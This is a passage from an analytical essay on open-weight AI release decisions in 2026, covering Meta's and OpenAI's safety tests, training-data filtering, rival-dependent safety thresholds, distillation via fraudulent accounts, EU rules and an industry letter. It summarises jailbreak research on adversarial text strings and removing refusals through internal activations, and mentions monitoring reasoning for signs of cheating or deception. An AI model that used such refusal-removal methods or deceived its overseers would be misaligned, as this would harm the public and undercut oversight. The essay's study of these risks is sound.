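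The timing suggests that Meta wrote the update with Muse Spark in mind, but it doesn't show that Meta lowered its standards to release the model. By October, Meta was using a differently named document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, to approve Muse Spark Open. Finding out whether that model would have passed in April requires checking the rules as well as the results.

#### Who decides?

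Under the April framework, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk could approve a release. Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also leads model development, so he has an interest in releasing the models.

In August, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. He wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how to release superintelligence. The plan is an improvement because the people building the models would no longer set the criteria. But he did not say that the board could stop a release, and he controls most of the votes that elect its members.

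His view of biological risk also fits open releases poorly. In the essay that Meta published that month, he noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious harm with them. He would rather control physical materials than knowledge, and would change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge." A company can do that with a hosted model, but if it had released the weights, the model that caused the harm would still be available even if the company made its next release safer.

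### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI faced the same problem before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In July, it had delayed the release to run more safety tests.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the main test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). To estimate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, they trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared these versions with other open and closed models.

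Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk in both areas. On some biology tests, gpt-oss did slightly better than other open models. OpenAI concluded that releasing it would add little danger. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

This is a better test for an open model than counting refusals, because it assumes the refusals will fail. But it can only estimate the worst case, because OpenAI's researchers had limited time, while outsiders can keep improving the model for years with better tools and data. A developer should therefore want a result well below its threshold before it publishes the weights.

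OpenAI could also expect gpt-oss to pass the test, because it had designed gpt-oss to perform about as well as its smaller closed models, which were weaker than o3. The result is a good reason to think the release was reasonably safe by 2025 standards, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if a valuable release had failed.

### Keeping dangerous material out of training

Safeguards would be more useful in open models if people couldn't easily remove them. Researchers have tried designing models to resist tampering and making trained models forget dangerous knowledge. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes criticism that these methods either weaken useful abilities or can be bypassed, but argues that it is too early to give up on them.

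Filtering the training data avoids part of this problem, because the model never learns the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from some models' training data. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also remained much weaker on dangerous biology after the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

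The protection has limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. The models were also tiny compared with Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open, and a larger one might work out more of the missing knowledge from ordinary science. Filtering also suits biology better than cybersecurity, where a model needs much of the same knowledge to fix a flaw as to exploit it.

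Filtering also requires early planning, because the developer has to choose the data before the most expensive part of training begins, perhaps a year before release. OpenAI filtered some dangerous material out of the data for gpt-oss, which it built to publish. A company that trains a closed model and later decides to open it can add safety training, but it can't filter the original data without training the model again from the start. Opening a previous flagship model therefore costs the company little revenue, but by then it is too late to use one of the more promising safeguards.

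### What other open developers have published

Amazon promised in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) not to deploy models that cross its risk thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place. That promise is harder to keep for Ergo than for the closed Nova models, because Amazon can monitor and filter its cloud customers' use of Ergo but not the use of Ergo on people's own machines. Ergo should therefore meet a stricter standard than a Nova model with the same abilities.

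The companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to set such thresholds included Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Those last three have all published some safety work, though the best-known examples, from 2025, deal more with refusals or filters than with the worst an attacker could do with the weights.

Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 compared how well K2 and other open models resisted harmful requests. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that check requests and answers for harmful content. A careful host can run them alongside Qwen, but an attacker would leave them out.

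DeepSeek was more direct about the problem. In the version of its R1 paper published in Nature, it rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and much better in DeepSeek's service, which adds a separate filtering system. People who download R1 don't get that filtering unless they add it themselves. DeepSeek also warned that further training could weaken a public model's protections.

Some of the most useful evidence about these companies' 2026 models comes from outside tests, such as AISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro and Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7. Both organisations tested the models after release, too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

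### Do safety findings decide releases or justify them?

A closed flagship model is weak evidence of a developer's motive. Suppose a developer that puts safety first would keep its flagship closed 90% of the time, and one that puts profit first would do so 80% of the time. If we initially thought the two motives equally likely, a closed flagship would shift the odds to only 9 to 8 in favour of safety.

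A failed test that stopped a profitable open release would be much stronger evidence. If the first developer would stop such a release one time in five and the second one time in fifty, a single example would change the odds to 10 to 1 in favor of the first.

| What an observer might see | Favours | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| A developer cancels a profitable open release after a failed test | Safety | No clear case |
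| A developer withholds weights when it has nothing to sell | Safety | GPT-2 |
| A developer withholds a model that it has rated below high risk | Profit | OpenAI's o3 |
| A developer loosens a threshold just before a launch that needs it | Profit | Meta in April 2026, but it also tightened other rules |
| A developer opens a model once it has a better one to sell | Profit | Muse Spark 1.2, but Meta added safety training |

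The o3 case is weaker than it looks because OpenAI rated o3 as a hosted model. It might have crossed the threshold if researchers had given it the same hostile training as gpt-oss. Still, OpenAI sold access to its models for years before it rated one as high risk in biology, so safety thresholds can't explain most of its closed releases.

Meta's record fits a profit motive somewhat better, since it had early plans for a paid model and, as Fortune (2026) also describes, wanted to compete with Chinese open models. A model also doesn't become less dangerous when its developer launches a better one, although releasing the older model may add less danger if rivals have already published something similar. But Meta accepted a slightly lower score for the open version, so its safety work was not just for show.

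The two motives can also work together. A company may keep a model closed for profit, which then gives it time to discover a real danger. Or it may decide to open a model for commercial reasons and use the tests only to decide how much safety training to add. The second case probably describes Muse Spark Open best.

Muse Wonder could be a clearer test of whether safety concerns can stop a release. Wang's reasons for keeping Meta's most advanced technology closed were security and performance, and the performance reason should weaken once Meta has a better model. If Meta then publishes Muse Wonder's weights without showing that its safeguards survive further training, the security reason will look like an excuse. If Meta instead keeps the weights closed after free models have caught up, and publishes a failed safety test as its reason, that would be good evidence that safety concerns can stop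 a release.

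## How does one firm's release or closure affect safety practice elsewhere?

An open release gives outside safety researchers a model to examine, but it can also give other developers a reason to relax their own safeguards. This harm is plausible because OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules take rivals' models into account, though neither company seems to have announced weakening a safeguard for this reason. If a developer later closes its models, that does little to reverse either effect, because the old weights remain in use.

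### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Marginal risk is the extra danger a release creates beyond what existing technology already makes possible. A developer that judges its models by marginal risk has to consider what others have released.

If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, lets the company "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

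Another passage in the same document may matter more. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether an ordinary release has sufficient safeguards, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI can do this without a special announcement, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar provision. Even if Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, it may go ahead partly because of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It must then publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant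 risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk.

#### How one release makes the next look safer

Suppose the chance of someone carrying out a catastrophic attack is 1% each year. Releasing a developer's model would raise that to 3%, but the developer's own rules let it add no more than half a percentage point. The developer has to improve the model's safeguards or not release it.

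A rival then publishes the weights of a model that raises the chance to 2.8%. The first developer's model would now add only 0.2 percentage points, so it passes, although neither the model nor its safeguards have changed.

Small additions can also build up. If ten developers each release a model that adds 0.4 percentage points, every release passes, but the yearly chance rises from 1% to 5%. If the developers had measured each release against the original 1%, the second would have failed.

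Some safety rules use a fixed baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons compares what a team could do with a new model to what it could do with the best models of 2023. One threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release can't change whether a model crosses these thresholds, but it can affect how the company responds to a model that does.

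#### Do the clauses push safeguards down?

Anthropic defends its approach by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. In the example, holding the first model back would have prevented two points of risk before the rival's release but only 0.2 points afterwards, for the same loss of income.

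Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic also warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if its rivals made no similar ones. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they prefer this honesty to promises a company won't keep, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

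The main objection to the clauses is that each release with weak safeguards can justify another. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this, because its safeguards can't fall below the weakest rival's. But that limit is very low when the rival's weights are open, since almost any hosted model is better protected than one whose refusals people can remove. A closed rival could also strengthen its safeguards later. The objection is therefore stronger for open releases than for closed ones.

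Companies already defend their own models by pointing to others. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with open models that people could already download. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, the company objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability, according to The Next Web. Both companies may have been right, but neither used the argument to remove a safeguard it had promised. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones continue, had not yet arisen.

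Comparing itself with competitors can also lead a firm to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic promises that once it has a model that can automate AI research, it will match or exceed its competitors' precautions and delay its own work if necessary. The promise applies only if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. A competitor that had published its model's weights would find it very hard to make that case, so one open release could end Anthropic's obligation to delay, though Anthropic could still choose to do so.

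### What outside researchers gain and lose

Researchers can test a closed model by sending it requests, and some developers also let them fine-tune it. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces its answers. It usually requires the weights, because researchers need to record and change the model's internal activity while it runs. No study seems to have measured how much safety research relies on open weights, but some well-known results clearly relied on them.

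In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of apparently meaningless text that made the models answer harmful requests. They needed the weights to find the strings, but many also worked on closed models such as GPT-3.5. A year later, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models and found that refusals depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. The discovery helped researchers understand refusals, but it also gave attackers a way to remove them with little computation.

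Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can do this kind of work on their own closed models and publish the results. Outsiders have to trust the findings, because they can't repeat the experiments or run their own.

When a developer stops releasing a model line, researchers can keep studying the old weights but may have to rebuild their tools for another line. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 tools that break the internal activity of its open Gemma 2 models into parts that are easier to interpret. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Each tool works on one part of one model, so researchers who move to another line, such as Qwen, can't reuse the tools as they are.

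Meta's closure of its flagship model in April 2026 probably did little damage to research, because many scientists use small models, which other developers kept publishing. Researchers lose more if a dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models. They can't study the internal workings behind it until an open model is capable enough to show the same behaviour, and by then the closed developers may have moved on to a model with different problems.

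### Who looks after old weights?

A flaw in an open model is especially hard to correct once people have built on the model, because a company that has fine-tuned the old version has to repeat that work on the corrected one. Even if Alibaba fixed a flaw in Qwen perfectly, many flawed derivatives would remain in use.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open models signed by many technology companies, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". No organisation seems to be generally responsible for correcting them. A hosting company can add filters or remove an unsafe model, and groups such as AISI can test it. Smith and colleagues note that the number of companies that compress and repackage models has grown. These companies could pass on warnings, but the models still run if they don't.

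Safety tests also go out of date as people find ways to get better performance from the same model, which is why OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities. People who retest an old open model can only warn others about it.

Closing a model line makes this problem worse because users no longer get a newer, better-tested version from the same developer. The continued downloads of Meta's models in 2026 suggest that old weights stay in use for a long time, but they don't show that the lack of maintenance has harmed anyone.

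### How closed developers respond to copying

Closed developers worry that rivals train on their models' outputs, a form of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, all of which publish open weights, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful for training a reasoning model. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

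Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. The totals also don't measure how much each rival's model improved. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That seems plausible, since training on thousands of coding answers doesn't teach a model what to refuse, but the copying developer can still add its own safety training. There is also disagreement about "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins" (Lichtenberg, 2026). In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint about copying hard to understand from an industry that has faced lawsuits over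 training on allegedly pirated books.

Anthropic's response may make outside safety research harder. The company now checks educational accounts and security research programmes more strictly because people often used them to set up fraudulent accounts. It also looks for very large numbers of similar requests focused on one ability, which an honest researcher might send when running a large safety test.

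Some developers withhold their models' full reasoning text. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Google and Anthropic began showing summaries of some models' reasoning in 2025. Researchers read the full text for signs that a model is cheating or planning to deceive someone, and a summary may leave those signs out. Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, can read all of its reasoning.

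Competition explains this change better than open releases do, and open releases can't have been the main cause. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning before DeepSeek published R1, and a rival can copy outputs just as easily if it keeps its own weights private.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act gives developers a small legal incentive to publish openly. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for businesses that build on their models. They are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use under a free and open-source licence, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

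Models with systemic risk don't get this exemption. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took almost four times that many. Most flagship models probably can't qualify, whatever their licence.

Licences with revenue limits almost certainly don't qualify for the exemption either. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act denies it to open-source products that their developers monetise. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, as those for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max do. A smaller model under Apache 2.0, such as Qwen3.8-27B, could still qualify. A developer that put a revenue limit on such a model would therefore have to document it more fully, so a stricter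 licence could give regulators slightly more information.

### Would a stronger legal incentive work?

Qiu and colleagues also model what happens when a regulator rewards openness. A developer makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The two agree how to divide the revenue, and then the developer chooses a level of openness, ω, between 0 and 1. If ω is below the regulator's threshold, θ, the developer pays a penalty, p, which could be the cost of extra documentation.

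The specialist then improves the model from quality α₀ to

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2.

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue if the model is fully closed, and c is the cost of running the model per unit of quality. When running costs are low, more openness leads to more improvement. But the developer gives up direct revenue as it opens the model and gains only a reputational benefit, ε, for each unit of quality. It also has to pay to document and release the model. It keeps the model closed if

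p < θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

Suppose the two companies split revenue equally, the threshold is 0.2, c is 0.01 and ε is 0.15. The penalty must then reach about 0.14 to get a company to open a model of quality 0.5, but about 1.34 for a model of quality 5. A penalty large enough to get a weak model opened may therefore have no effect on a strong one.

The result can be good or bad for the two companies:

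- **Both gain.** If the initial model is weak, a moderate rule can make opening it worthwhile, and the specialist improves it enough to benefit both. Without the rule, the developer would keep the model closed after they had agreed on how to share the revenue.
- **The specialist gains at the developer's expense.** If the model is stronger, the developer loses sales by opening it, but the specialist can adapt it more cheaply.
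- **Both lose.** If the threshold is too demanding for the penalty, the developer pays the penalty and stays closed. If both are too high, it withdraws the model.

The European exemption saves a developer only some paperwork, and nothing for flagship models with systemic risk, so on this theory it should rarely persuade anyone to open a valuable model. But the theory leaves out safety risks, and it includes only one developer, so it can't show how rivals would react to a release. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

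### The July 2026 letter

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 changed what American companies asked of their government. Eight days later, a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft wrote a letter urging policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune (2026)). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that K3 triggered the campaign, although Moonshot had not yet published the weights. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed the letter, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Elastic and Redis, which had once restricted their own software, also signed.

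The letter's signatories argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also ask the government not to treat all distillation as theft. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent open models from being restricted in the name of safety.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control. But he doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while defending against it could take years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently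 capable models, open or closed.

Amodei's biological example is a good objection to the letter's comparison with open-source software, where defenders can often fix a flaw once they find it. The example doesn't show that open models help attackers more than defenders overall, and he says testing should settle that question.

Companies' positions partly follow their business interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. But OpenAI signed the letter supporting open-weight AI, as did Google, which also keeps its flagship models closed. Signing required little of them, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish or test a model. The letter is strong evidence that a rival's release can change companies' lobbying, but not that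 it changes their safety work.

### What closing can and cannot reverse

| Effect on others | Main cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers accept more risk because rivals have | Openness, and weakly protected closed models | Written rules allow it, but no announced case |
| Outsiders can study models from the inside | Openness | Strong examples, but no overall measure |
| Researchers have to rebuild tools for another model line | Reclosing | Plausible, and probably a small effect so far |
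| People use old weights that nobody maintains | Openness, made worse by reclosing | Good evidence of use, none of harm |
| Closed developers hide reasoning text | Competition | OpenAI gave it as a reason |
| Companies lobby against restrictions | Openness, and fear of a ban | Strong for the July letter |

Suppose the rival in the earlier example keeps its next model closed. The yearly chance of an attack stays at 2.8%, because attackers still have the weights the rival already published. Closing the next model prevents only the added risk from that model, and may not prevent it for long if another developer publishes a similar one a few months later.
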